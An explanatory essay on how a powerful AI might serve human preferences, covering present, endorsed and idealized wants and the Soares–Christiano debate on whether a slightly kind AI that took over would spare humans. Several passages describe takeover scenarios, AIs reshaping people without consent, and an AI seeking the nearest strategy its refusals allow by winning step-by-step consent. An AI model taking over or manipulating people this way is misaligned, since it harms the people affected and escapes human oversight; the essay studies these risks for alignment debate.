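# Current, Reflective or Idealized Preferences: What Kindness to Humans on Their Own Terms Means

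## What kindness on humans' own terms could mean

Suppose an AI far more capable than any human had goals of its own, cared about humans only a little, and wanted to spend a small part of its resources helping them on their own terms. To find out what they wanted, it could watch what they choose or ask them. It could also work out what they would want if they knew more, or model the people they might become after much more thought. These methods often agree, but when they disagree, the disagreement matters more if the helper is powerful, because an AI able to rebuild a society or edit a mind could make a mistake that nobody could undo.

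The question comes from AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems. Some people in the field hope that slight kindness in an otherwise indifferent AI would be enough to give humans a decent future, and the researchers Nate Soares and Paul Christiano have argued about this at length. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that has somehow acquired a preference for "free people getting what they want" and lists things it might do. It might grant every wish until someone wished for the destruction of humanity. It might fulfill all of people's apparent preferences, including those for spite and vengeance. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let people change while steering the changes toward its own tastes. The page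 offers these as illustrations, not predictions, but they show that "free people getting what they want" could mean very different futures.

### What a preference is

The entry *Preferences* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that a particular person or group ranks one thing as better or worse than another.

Everyday English uses "preference" more loosely than this. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four uses. A dog that prefers ground beef to dry food enjoys the beef more. A politician who prefers one policy to another judges it superior, whether or not she enjoys it. An employer's "racial preferences" improve some applicants' chances, without implying that anybody likes those applicants better. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the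 salad only wants to know which she will choose. For economics, Hausman favors the second use, judgment, in the form of a ranking that covers everything the person considers relevant. Making such a ranking takes more thought than noticing what one enjoys, and it leaves more room for error.

Choices are the easiest thing for a helper to observe, and in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. But people also have preferences about matters they never get to choose. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Marty, who may prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. Such preferences would matter a good deal for an AI that could stop hurricanes. Choices also depend on what else is available. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite dinner guest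 named Erna declines the last apple in a bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. An observer who recorded only what she ate might wrongly conclude that she likes apples more when oranges are available.

Stated preferences can also mislead. A traveler who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get a very long layover that she never thought to rule out. Ellis and Huang (2026), who give this example in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people convey their preferences better by choosing or by describing. Their 267 American participants each chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent. One agent received a participant's choices and another received the instructions, and both tried to predict what that participant would pick in 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices was right 74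 percent of the time and the agent with the instructions 71 percent. As few as two choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. The gap nearly vanished when an AI wrote the instructions, so the difficulty lay in how people put their preferences into words, not in using words at all. Choices worked better for about half of the participants, instructions worked better for a quarter, and the two worked equally well for the rest. When asked which agent should act for them, participants picked the better one about as often as they would have by chance.

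A person's choices can also be inconsistent with each other. Some of the lottery questions tested for a kind of reversal associated with the economist Maurice Allais. In an example with invented sums, a person chooses a certain $30 over an 80 percent chance of $45. When both probabilities are cut to a quarter of their original values, the same person chooses a 20 percent chance of $45 over a 25 percent chance of $30. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out that combination. If *u* is the value the person places on a sum, with *u*(0) = 0, the first choice implies *u*(30) > 0.8 × *u*(45). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25 × *u*(30) > 0.2 × *u*(45), which contradicts the second choice. A helper that follows the person's choices can act on both, but one that requires consistent preferences has to overrule one of them, and the theory gives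 no basis for deciding which.

Sometimes people have no settled preference to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences: those she could fill in exactly one way by thinking a little more, those she could fill in several ways, and those she cannot fill at all. For example, she may be unable to say whether the death of a friend would be worse than the deaths of two acquaintances. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of those things but a poor target in itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through their dealings with the system that serves them, and that a snapshot may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. If that is right, a helper who asks people what they prefer may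 change their answer.

### Four readings of what people want

*Present wants* are what a person wants now, as their choices or statements show, without any correction. A helper that serves these wants does what the person asks or what their behavior suggests they want, and must decide which to follow when the two conflict.

*Endorsed wants* are the wants that a person, as they now are, wants to have and to act on. They depend on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such desires central to being a person. His best-known example, summarized in course notes from Pomona College, is an unwilling addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. The addict's craving is a present want but not an endorsed one.

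*Informed preferences* are what a person would want, for themselves as they are, if they knew and vividly grasped the relevant facts. The philosopher Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), describes a traveler named Lonnie who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want if he were in the actual Lonnie's position, because full knowledge might have given the informed Lonnie quite different interests of his own.

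*Extrapolated volition* is what a person would want after large gains in knowledge, thought and character, as worked out by someone else. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that an AI should act on the combined extrapolation of all humankind. He begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but would want box B if he knew the diamond was there. Yudkowsky then extends the extrapolation to a Fred who has studied for years and perhaps become smarter, and whom today's Fred might not recognize.

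Informed preferences and extrapolated volition are both idealizations, which replace a person's actual preferences with those the person would have under better conditions. They differ by degree, which Yudkowsky measures as "distance". A person would readily accept a short-distance extrapolation once it was explained, would need extended education and argument to accept a medium-distance one, and would today find a long-distance one "blankly incomprehensible". Fred's diamond is a short-distance case and fits either label.

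*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the options differently. It lists six things an AI might follow: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, a person's interests and moral values. The first three belong to present wants as defined here. Interests and moral values are not kinds of preference, because something can be in a person's interest, or morally right, even if that person would not want it under any conditions.

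### Who sets the content of the help

Gabriel asks whether we want an agent to do what we "intend it to do" or what is good for us. These options correspond to two kinds of care. In *deferential care*, the person being helped determines what the help consists of. In *benefactor-defined care*, the helper determines this, based on their own view of what is good for the person.

In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts something close to deferential care at the center of niceness. On his account, nice agents give others' preferences some weight in their own right, and help others "on their own terms" when doing so requires little sacrifice. He contrasts them with a caricature of a utilitarian who calculates that Jim enjoys trashy television less than he would enjoy Mozart, and wants to intervene.

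The two kinds of care can look alike from outside. A helper may bring Lonnie water because he asked for it (deferential help) or because the helper believes it is good for him (benefactor-defined help). If Lonnie changed his mind while the helper's opinion stayed the same, only the deferential help would change.

Neither acting on people's stated wishes nor extrapolating from them is safe in every case. Yudkowsky writes that in everyday life, a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of meddling in others' lives to help them. He allows exceptions, such as between parents and children. But he imagines a genie that warns Fred that his wish is dangerous and, when Fred tells it to stop arguing, grants the wish anyway. He sees little moral difference between that and shooting Fred.

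Present wants and endorsed wants are attitudes a person already has, even if they are hard to read. Informed preferences and extrapolated volition belong to a version of the person who does not exist yet and may never exist, so a helper has to infer them. Acting on them might be deference to the same person in a better position to judge, or it might be benefactor-defined care described more respectfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a related danger in theories that count only some of a person's preferences toward her welfare, which is that paternalism is hard to avoid if other people decide which ones count.

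### Mara's request

In a hypothetical case, Mara's brother has died, and she asks a powerful helper to permanently remove her grief for him, which it can do. She is ashamed of wanting this. She does not know how grief usually changes with time, and she has had no leave from work to mourn. If the helper removed her grief, she would be content afterward.

A helper that served Mara's present wants would remove her grief. One that served the wants she endorses would hesitate because she is ashamed of wanting this, and would need to find out whether she rejects the wish itself or only dreads what her family would think of it. Her informed preference depends on facts she lacks. She might rather wait if she knew that grief like hers usually eases, and might ask with more conviction if she knew that it usually doesn't. After decades more reflection, she might see the grief as part of loving her brother,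 or think she had been right to let it go, and the Mara who is asking now might not recognize either view as her own.

Two facts about her do not fit neatly under any one reading. She might never have made the request if she had had a month's leave, and her contentment afterwards would result from the same change it seems to justify.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Data alone can't settle which of Mara's wants deserves to be followed. Gabriel makes the general point that nobody can work out what ought to happen just by studying what people do or already believe, because people can be mistaken. That question needs philosophical argument, which can show that a reading has consequences its own defenders would reject, or that it depends on an unstated standard. Argument is much less useful for estimating how common cases like Mara's are. Finding out whether most grieving people would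 withdraw a request like hers after learning the facts requires empirical research.

Some mathematical limits apply to a helper however powerful it is, provided that the assumptions of the proof apply to it. Gabriel cites one such result from the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. It concerns reward functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much somebody wants it. Ng and Russell showed that many different reward functions would make any observed behavior optimal. The simplest gives every outcome the same score, so that no behavior is better than any other. A helper could therefore watch Mara for years and still need some further assumption about how her behavior relates to her wants. The proof doesn't show which assumption is correct or how hard it would be to find a reasonable one.

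Experiments can measure how well one party anticipates another's wants, and how people behave when they have the power to overrule someone. The results depend on the standard used. Ellis and Huang scored their AI agents against what participants later chose for themselves, so their study measured present wants and could not show whether participants would stand by those choices on reflection. Experiments are also limited to stakes that an ethics board will approve, which rules out permanently removing someone's grief.

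To study stakes closer to Mara's, researchers have to follow up people who have already been overruled, or who have lived for years with a loss or a lack of options. These studies can show how many are grateful later and how many still object. But the person who answers may no longer be quite the person who was overruled. If researchers interviewed Mara a year after the procedure, she would say she was content, and they would still have to decide how much authority to give her answer.

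Trials and records of recommender systems and AI assistants come closest to the original question in one respect, because their developers have already had to choose some version of what people want and apply it to very large numbers of users. These records can show the effects of that choice, including whether users' wants shift over time. Satisfaction figures are less useful than they seem. *Constructive Alignment* points out that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect their users' agency from systems that have shaped what users came to want. Telling them apart requires some measure of what people wanted before the system reached them. Because developers chose the target in these systems, the records are better evidence about how each reading affects people than about which one an AI with goals of its own would adopt.

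## How exact an AI's kindness would have to be

Soares and Christiano argued in 2023 in the comments under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares held that humans happen to care about minds very different from their own, and that an AI need not. Christiano did not dispute that, but he objected to a stronger idea he found in both Soares's and Yudkowsky's writing, that an AI which took over the world would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms.

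Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring about the preferences of existing weak agents. He measured it by the share of its resources that an agent would spend helping them get what they want. He thought humans would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources this way, even on creatures with no power over them. In his view, humans kill cows because it helps them achieve some other goal, and would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He expected an AI's preferences to be messy, like human ones, and saw almost no pressure that would remove a very slight concern for others. He therefore saw little reason to be confident that AIs would spend less than a trillionth of their resources on kindness. He thought that if they spent a billionth, humans might not have to die at all. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, and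 he set aside the separate danger of a spiteful AI.

### Many ways to satisfy a preference

Soares granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on these preferences "in precisely the right way", people alive now would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he thought most ways of doing it would go badly. He renamed Christiano's idea *pseudokindness*, because "kindness" suggests too much. A pseudokind AI gives some weight to the preferences of existing weaker agents, however it happens to interpret "preferences".

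An AI might try to be kind by granting wishes, but only the most careful people would use their wishes in ways that left them alive and well. If it set out to satisfy a baby's preferences, it might not let the baby grow up. It might also follow what people choose, what they say, or the opinions of people who have thought very little. Extrapolated volition, or some repaired version of it, would be a small part of this range of possibilities. Soares accepted that a superintelligent AI could work out which reading humans would endorse, but he doubted that this would be the one it cared about.

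He also doubted that humans are an example of pseudokindness. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien civilization would likewise teach it friendship before they would fulfill its desires.

Christiano thought that ordinary helpers try something else if the creatures they are trying to help really dislike the help. Some utilitarians might carry on even if the recipients considered the "help" as bad as murder, but he thought this unusual. He thought most people would ask the recipients, learn that they objected, and not go ahead.

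Soares replied that he had a different failure in mind, in which the creatures' preferences are not very consistent, so they might endorse each step and still reach an outcome they would not have endorsed if someone had extrapolated their volition first. He took Christiano to be claiming that most minds people could build would care slightly about extrapolated volition, and he found this much harder to believe than the claim that they would care about preferences in some sense.

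Christiano said this was not his claim. He was asking whether humans trying to be kind to a weaker species that could communicate clearly would impose an outcome the species considered as bad as death. He wrote that, in practice, respecting someone's preferences often involves ideas like autonomy and self-determination, and that a helper does not have to go "all the way to extrapolated volition in order to avoid killing ...".

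By the end, Soares had changed his view somewhat. He still thought that humans could easily wreck another species by giving it power before wisdom, and that an AI was more likely to care about "grant all their wishes" than "do right by them". But he now took more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep existing humans alive and warp them in some direction it preferred. He said Christiano's argument plausibly supported a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 for this, and he did not know where he would settle.

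### Avoiding disaster and achieving a good future

Christiano and Soares were partly answering different questions. Christiano was mainly asking how exact an AI's kindness must be to avoid disaster, meaning something the people affected would consider as bad as death. Soares's remarks about extrapolated volition are mostly about how exact that kindness must be to give people a good future, though he also expected many inexact kinds of care to end in disaster.

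Christiano's ordinary helper does well at avoiding disaster. It needs to know very little about what people want, as long as it asks before it acts, describes its plans in terms people understand, accepts a refusal, and does not interfere with their ability to object. An AI that rewired everyone's brain to approve of it would hear no objections. But a refusal only helps it learn what to avoid. People might accept a safe and rather dull settlement because nobody offered anything better, so consultation alone would not give them a good future.

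Soares's example of wishes is less of a problem for a helper that consults people than for one that grants each wish at once. If one person wishes for the end of humanity, everyone else will object. Someone who ruins only their own mind is a harder case, because they wanted the change when they asked for it and may object only when it is too late. Consultation does little for the baby, who can show distress but has no view about growing up. A helper might keep it warm and fed, prevent it from ever growing up, and never hear a complaint. Most adults would call that a terrible loss, but the helper could not learn this from what the baby wants now.

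The argument about endorsed steps is a more serious problem for Christiano, because such steps can also lead to disaster. Suppose the helper removes Mara's grief. Now content, she agrees to lose her tendency to worry, and then the attachments that cause most of her worrying. She ends up feeling nothing for her surviving family. She agreed to each change at the time, but the Mara who first asked for help might have thought the result as bad as dying.

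A helper could guard against this by forecasting where the chain leads and asking the first Mara about it. That requires good prediction but no theory of what an ideal Mara would want. The check would help prevent disasters, but it would be worse at allowing moral progress, because people today could block any future they find repugnant, including one they would be right to welcome.

The examples of the fish and the aliens weaken Christiano's use of humans as evidence. If human kindness always comes mixed with a wish to improve its recipients, humans are not an example of an agent that simply gives others what they want. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* made a related point: they loathed factory farming and would spend a large fraction of their resources to end it, yet would be untroubled by a future without chickens. An AI with that attitude to humans might treat everyone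 alive well and see no reason for there to be any more of them. But Soares did not argue that humans would force friendship on aliens who refused it, and the commenter did not propose killing any chickens. Both examples are better evidence that help could fall short of a good future than that it could end in disaster.

Another commenter asked whether the worst case wasn't just leaving the aliens alone, and added that a helper can also care about how the aliens reflect. Vladimir Nesov suggested strict nonintervention as a first approximation to pseudokindness. The AI would seal people off together with their surroundings, give them some computing power and let them run. He thought that talk of preferences makes helpers look for ways to intervene, when they should offer acceptable options without manipulation. He noted that people left alone could still destroy themselves, since humanity's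 present danger from AI did not come from outside.

### Whether kindness would survive reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, had a different objection. Even if an AI started with something like kindness, he expected its concept of kindness to change once it became far more powerful and thought harder about it. The AI might decide that minds that already exist deserve no priority over all the minds that could exist. Habryka thought it more likely than not that he would come to hold that view himself. Or the AI might be kind to an idealized human that present humans would not recognize as one of them.

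Habryka compared this to a premodern person who finds it strange that future people will do nothing for the gods in the sky. Those future people do nothing because they no longer believe that "gods" describes anything well, not because they have become callous. He expected that "agent", "existing" and "preferences" might look just as confused to an AI that understood the world better.

Christiano asked whether this meant that humans, with enough time to think, would want to destroy existing agents and replace them with something better. He did not believe humans would give up 99 percent of their kindness to those who already exist. Habryka rejected this summary and said he meant that the concept would break down unpredictably, with different results for different minds. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought the argument still implied that humans,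 on reflection, would cause human extinction, which he found implausible. He expected most humans or aliens to preserve existing people who did not want to stop existing.

Another reply was that an AI with any kindness would not put itself through a change if it could predict that the results would horrify it. Habryka answered that the results would horrify him but not the AI, just as the reasoning that leads some people to hedonic utilitarianism horrifies him but not them.

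If Habryka is right, even the modest aim of avoiding disaster is at risk, because a habit of asking people first won't protect them once the AI stops thinking their answers matter. But his argument supports uncertainty more than a confident prediction. If reflection could take kindness in thousands of directions, some would presumably still leave existing people alone, though we can't infer how many from his doubts about his own future values.

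### The book's list

Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2025, in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It. They suppose that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want", and list ways this could go wrong. Some were described earlier, such as an unguarded wish for humanity's destruction or permanent rule by the values of the 2020s. In another, the AI separates people so that they cannot kill each other and gives each a limited supply of wishes, and all but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives. A different AI counts nearly all living things equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. A third digitizes everyone's brain and leaves the copies alone in a simulation, where the first to master the environment become dictators until the stars die out.

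A helper that consulted people would catch some of these mistakes before making them. Most people would object to the wish for destruction, and those who consider digitization a form of death would object to that. In the nematode case, consulting humans protects them only if the AI gives their answers special weight. Dictators are a danger if the AI leaves people alone, but it's possible that nobody would object to being left alone at the start. It's also possible that nobody alive when the AI adopts the values of the 2020s would object, even if their descendants come to hate those values.

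Soares and Yudkowsky also argue that an AI's preferences would distort one another. Humans who want to preserve nature might still, if they had the power, remove mosquitoes that kill children or anesthetize animals that parasites eat alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. For the same reason, they say, having some humanlike values is different from having all human values at a low weight. An AI with nearly perfect values but no preference for novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever.

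They conclude that an AI must care about us "in precisely the right way" to give us "anything". Their list does not support a claim that strong, because some of the AIs on it give humans a habitable world or a supply of wishes without caring in the right way. The examples make a good case that inexact care would rarely produce a future people would be glad of, but a weaker case that it would produce nothing.

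They write that people could in principle build an AI that aims at whatever humans are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser, without first listing every human desire. But they think today's training methods cannot realistically achieve this.

### Later answers

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and deprive it of well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Scanning people's brains and running the copies might reduce that loss to a trillionth. An AI would give up more by preserving the Earth than by keeping people's bodies alive, so one with very little concern for humans might boil the oceans while keeping people in shelters.

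He guessed that there was an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough. Together, these give a roughly 70 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68) that a small motive exists and is enough to protect humans from the dangers of industrial expansion. After adding other dangers, including deaths during the takeover, he estimated a 25 percent chance of extinction if AIs take over, with about half of all people dying on average. Even if humanity survived, he expected the long-run future to be much worse than it could have been.

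These estimates depend on what counts as death. Greenblatt includes changes made without informed consent that a person would consider about as bad as dying, or that would turn them into someone extremely different. He counts digitizing people without their consent only if they would not be fine with it on reflection, so his standard involves some idealization. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagined an AI digitizing people because it had decided that it knew better than they did what they would want after a month's thought. The commenter thought that preserving people exactly as they are was a narrow target even for an AI that was slightly nice. Greenblatt disagreed. He thought that if people regard digitization as death, not digitizing them without their consent is a "pretty natural" form of respect, and that keeping their bodies alive takes few additional resources.

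Another commenter questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would do anything for them. The commenter pointed out that a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents does not spend 1 percent of her money on apples, and may buy only peaches. The same applies to an AI whose other goals gain value in proportion to its resources. Suppose it has resources *R* and sparing humanity takes a fraction *c* of them. If it values sparing humanity at a fixed amount *v*, it will do so only if *v* > *cR*, which fails once *R* is large enough. If it is instead willing to use a share *s* of whatever it has, the condition is *sR* > *cR*. The *R* cancels, so it spares humanity whenever *s* > *c*, however large its resources. Greenblatt said he meant this second kind of caring, and agreed that some AIs might not have it. Such an AI could understand exactly what people want, care about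 it slightly, and still give them nothing.

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) questions whether developers need to get an AI's motives exactly right. He accepts that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would create a world of almost no value to humans. He makes an exception for goals that put "non-trivial weight on something exactly right", which leaves some room for Christiano's hope. But he thinks developers should avoid building AIs that pursue long-term goals this forcefully, and should aim for ones that follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as seizing power. He thinks these motives can tolerate more error, much as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use without matching human judgment on every picture.

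Carlsmith's proposal is about AIs that do not take over, so it would not help people already living under an AI that had taken over. Still, his distinction between rejecting actions and pursuing outcomes also applies to kindness. An AI that refused to do things to people against their will could misunderstand much about human happiness and still avoid many disasters, whereas an AI that set out to make their lives go well would need to know what a good life is. Carlsmith acknowledges that relying on such refusals has a weakness, because an AI with other long-term goals may look for the nearest strategy its refusals still allow. If it will not change people against their will, it may try to get them to agree to each change.

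## Present wants and the wants people endorse

Christiano's ordinary helper, which asks first and accepts a refusal, relies on a person's present wants. The main argument for doing so is that she can recognize these wants and correct the helper's mistakes about them. If it brings tea when she wanted coffee, she can say so. This check is much weaker when a helper serves an idealized version of her, because it can attribute her objections to the ignorance that the idealization removes, and she may have no way to prove it wrong.

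Respect also matters here. In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher Peter Strawson contrasts two attitudes toward people. Usually we argue with them, resent them and feel grateful to them. But we can also view someone as a thing "to be managed or handled or cured or trained", and then we can negotiate with him but not reason with him. Strawson thought this second attitude was appropriate toward the severely deranged and, to some extent, young children, and that we could take it toward anyone for short periods. He was writing about blame and free will, but a helper that treated everything people said as a symptom to interpret would be taking this attitude toward everyone, all the time.

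Acting on people's present wants also leaves them free to live in ways the helper thinks pointless. Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding sect whose members spend their own money filling their garages with paperclips. He calls preferences about what other people do within a space that is properly theirs "meddling preferences", and he thinks a nice agent would mostly leave the sect alone. The agent can do that without deciding whether paperclips are worth having.

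### Mistakes, wording and mixed signals

Railton's dehydrated traveler, Lonnie, wants milk that will make him worse. Someone who defends present wants can reply that Lonnie wants the milk only because he wants to feel better, which is also a present want. The helper can tell him he is dehydrated and let him choose again. This works for many mistakes, because the false belief is only about how to get what the person wants. It works less well when the belief has changed what the person ultimately wants. A man who came to hate his neighbor because of a false rumor may still want to see the neighbor ruined after he learns the truth. The reply also fails if Lonnie doesn't want to hear about his health, since that is a present want too.

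More information does not always settle what a person wants. A patient may agree to an operation after hearing that 90 out of 100 people survive it, and refuse after hearing that 10 out of 100 die. The facts are the same and she means both answers, so whoever describes the operation partly determines her choice. A helper can give her both descriptions, but if her answer then depends on which she heard last, her present wants don't settle what to do.

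People's answers can also change when the facts and the question stay the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, changed their answer to the same pair about 6 to 20 percent of the time on average. They changed their answers less often when almost every feature favored the same patient than when the features were more divided. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the side on which each patient appeared, so the layout may explain some of the changes.

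The participants were making hypothetical judgments about strangers, not saying what they wanted for their own lives. But the study suggests that a helper that ignored unstable answers would not be neutral. Participants who based their choices on more of the features were less consistent, as were those who took longer to answer, so the helper would favor people who take less into account. Some participants also came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or they may have been tired, and their choices alone would not show which. A helper that considers only present wants can't distinguish an arbitrary change from one that came from adopting new values, yet Keswani and colleagues say that whether an AI should follow the earlier answer, the later one or neither depends on which it was.

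People also say one thing and do another. A man says he wants to spend his evenings with his children but spends them on his phone. If the helper goes by what he does, it treats every lapse as a considered choice, but if it goes by what he says, it may be serving the image he likes to present to others. It also matters when the helper asks. Watson (1975) points out in *Free Agency* that a desire can influence someone's judgment while it lasts, so that he sincerely calls a thing worth having only while he craves it.

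### Which day's wants to serve

A helper with power over people's whole lives must also decide whether to serve the wants they have now or the ones they will have later. If it serves today's wants forever, it locks them in, including those that people would have outgrown. If it aims to satisfy whatever people want later, it has a reason to change what they want. Suppose a woman loves climbing mountains, which is expensive, dangerous and often disappointing. A helper trying to maximize her satisfaction over her lifetime might do better by making her love watching paint dry, because that want is easy to satisfy completely.

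*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) raises this problem with Alice, a user whose wants an AI has influenced. If the initial Alice would find the outcome horrifying and consider the influence manipulative, it is hard to call the AI aligned just because the later Alice is satisfied. The paper then states eight possible answers as mathematical objectives.

A helper could avoid both problems by serving the wants people have at each moment, without planning to make later wants easier to satisfy. It would have no incentive to freeze anyone's wants or to reshape them. But it would be a poor helper, because it could not provide for wants people don't have yet, for example by saving for someone's old age. It would also still change people by accident.

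A helper that plans ahead could instead ask people how they want their wants to change. Most people already want room to change their minds, so respecting their present wants prevents much of the lock-in. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes changes in preference that happen through drift, volition and transformation. A person might be happy to drift away from her taste in music, and might choose to become more patient, yet dread being turned into someone else. But some people don't want room to change. A man may ask the helper to make sure he never loses his faith, and if the helper does so, it binds a later self who can no longer object.

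Serving a person's wants as they stood on any particular date favors either their earlier or their later self. The most defensible rule is probably to let present wants decide which changes the helper may deliberately cause, and otherwise to serve new wants as they arise. This protects the climber, and it would let the man of faith lose his faith in the ordinary way. But the helper has to know which changes it caused, which is difficult when it is involved in most of what people do.

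### Should a refusal count for more than a request?

When an act is permanent, there is a good case for giving a refusal more weight than a request. Someone who regrets refusing can usually still change her mind, but she may not be able to undo a request that a helper has carried out. A refusal is also easier to interpret. "Don't alter my memory" rules out something fairly definite, while "make me happy" could mean many things, some of which the person would hate. Carlsmith's idea of boundaries supports the same conclusion. If someone's mind is hers, a helper needs her permission to change it, but her permission does not oblige the helper to change it.

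The case for honoring a refusal is weaker when the refusal has permanent consequences. A man with a treatable infection may refuse antibiotics because he believes they are poison, and die. Here reversibility favors treating him, and only the boundary around his body favors leaving him alone. It is also unclear what counts as leaving people alone if the helper already runs their water supply. "Stop" and "carry on" can each be a request or a refusal, depending on what the helper was doing before. One person's refusal may also block another's urgent request. Carlsmith accepts that preventing serious harm to others, such as child abuse, can justify crossing a boundary.

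So a refusal deserves extra weight mainly when it protects a person's own body or mind and when waiting leaves their options open. In the antibiotics case, the man's present wants justify explaining the facts and asking again, but not forcing the treatment on him. Anyone who thinks force is right here would have to justify it by some other standard.

### Frankfurt's addicts

*Constructive Alignment* describes preferences as layered and points out that this leaves unclear which layer has authority. Frankfurt's account of second-order desires offers an answer that uses only attitudes people already have.

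Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act. A person has a *second-order volition* when she wants a particular desire to be her will, which is more than wanting to have the desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients. The doctor does not want to take the drug, and may arrange things so that he can't. A helper that inferred from his wish for the craving that he wanted the drug would be seriously mistaken.

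The unwilling addict has both a craving and a desire to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When the craving wins, he can say that it moved him against his will, even though the craving was his own. Frankfurt compares him with a "wanton" addict, who may have the same two conflicting desires but does not care which wins. A third, willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. A helper that served endorsed wants would help the unwilling addict quit and, other things being equal, leave the willing addict to his habit. It could consider only the strength of the wanton's desires.

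Frankfurt was explaining what it takes to be a person and to have free will, not proposing a rule for helpers. But his idea makes an appealing rule because it lets a helper favor one of a person's conflicting wants without imagining a wiser version of that person. The man with the phone can say that he wants to act on his wish to be with his children, and he can correct a helper that gets this wrong. Some trials of recommender systems follow a similar principle by showing users what they say they ideally want to see.

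The willing addict shows a limit of the rule. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon notes that on Frankfurt's account the addict acts freely but lacks free will, because the desire he acts on only happens to be the one he wants to act on. If he changed his mind tomorrow, he would still take the drug. A helper that cared about what he might endorse later, as well as what he endorses now, would want him to be able to stop, even if he never wished to.

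### Lewis on valuing

The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of value on a similar idea. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), he held that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value something, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* explains, is to desire to desire it. Conditions are ideal when a person has "full imaginative acquaintance" with the thing, which means vividly imagining what having it would be like.

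Lewis's theory therefore has two parts, and a helper can adopt one without the other. What a person values now depends on what she now desires to desire, while what is actually valuable depends on what she would desire to desire if she could imagine it adequately. A helper who serves endorsed wants uses only the first part. For example, a man who has never lived anywhere quiet may value city life, in Lewis's sense, without any real idea of the alternative. A helper serving his endorsed wants would help him stay in the city, while one following the whole theory would first want to know how he would respond if he properly imagined the countryside.

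Frankfurt's doctor is a problem for Lewis's definition of valuing as desiring to desire. The doctor desires to desire the drug, but only for what the craving will teach him, so it would be odd to say that he values the drug. A helper using Lewis's definition would have to exclude desires that someone wants to have only for their side effects.

### Where the authority comes from

If a desire gains authority because the person wants to have it, that second desire may seem to need a third to support it, and so on without end. Frankfurt recognized this problem and replied that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. For example, a person who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on her work can properly say that the question of whether she wants to want that does not arise.

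Watson thought this reply was either lame or an admission that higher-order desires are not what matters. A second-order desire is just another desire, so adding one to a conflict doesn't explain why it should prevail. A person could even be a wanton about her second-order desires and not care which of them prevailed. And if decisive commitment gives a desire its authority, she could commit herself directly to an action, without forming any desires about her desires.

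Frankfurt later appealed to "satisfaction", roughly that a person has no inclination to change her desires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, argues that both answers stop the regress but that neither gives sufficient grounds for personhood. The regress is less of a problem for a helper, which can stop asking once further questions no longer change the person's answer. Watson's objection matters more, because a helper that sides with one desire against another needs a reason the person could accept.

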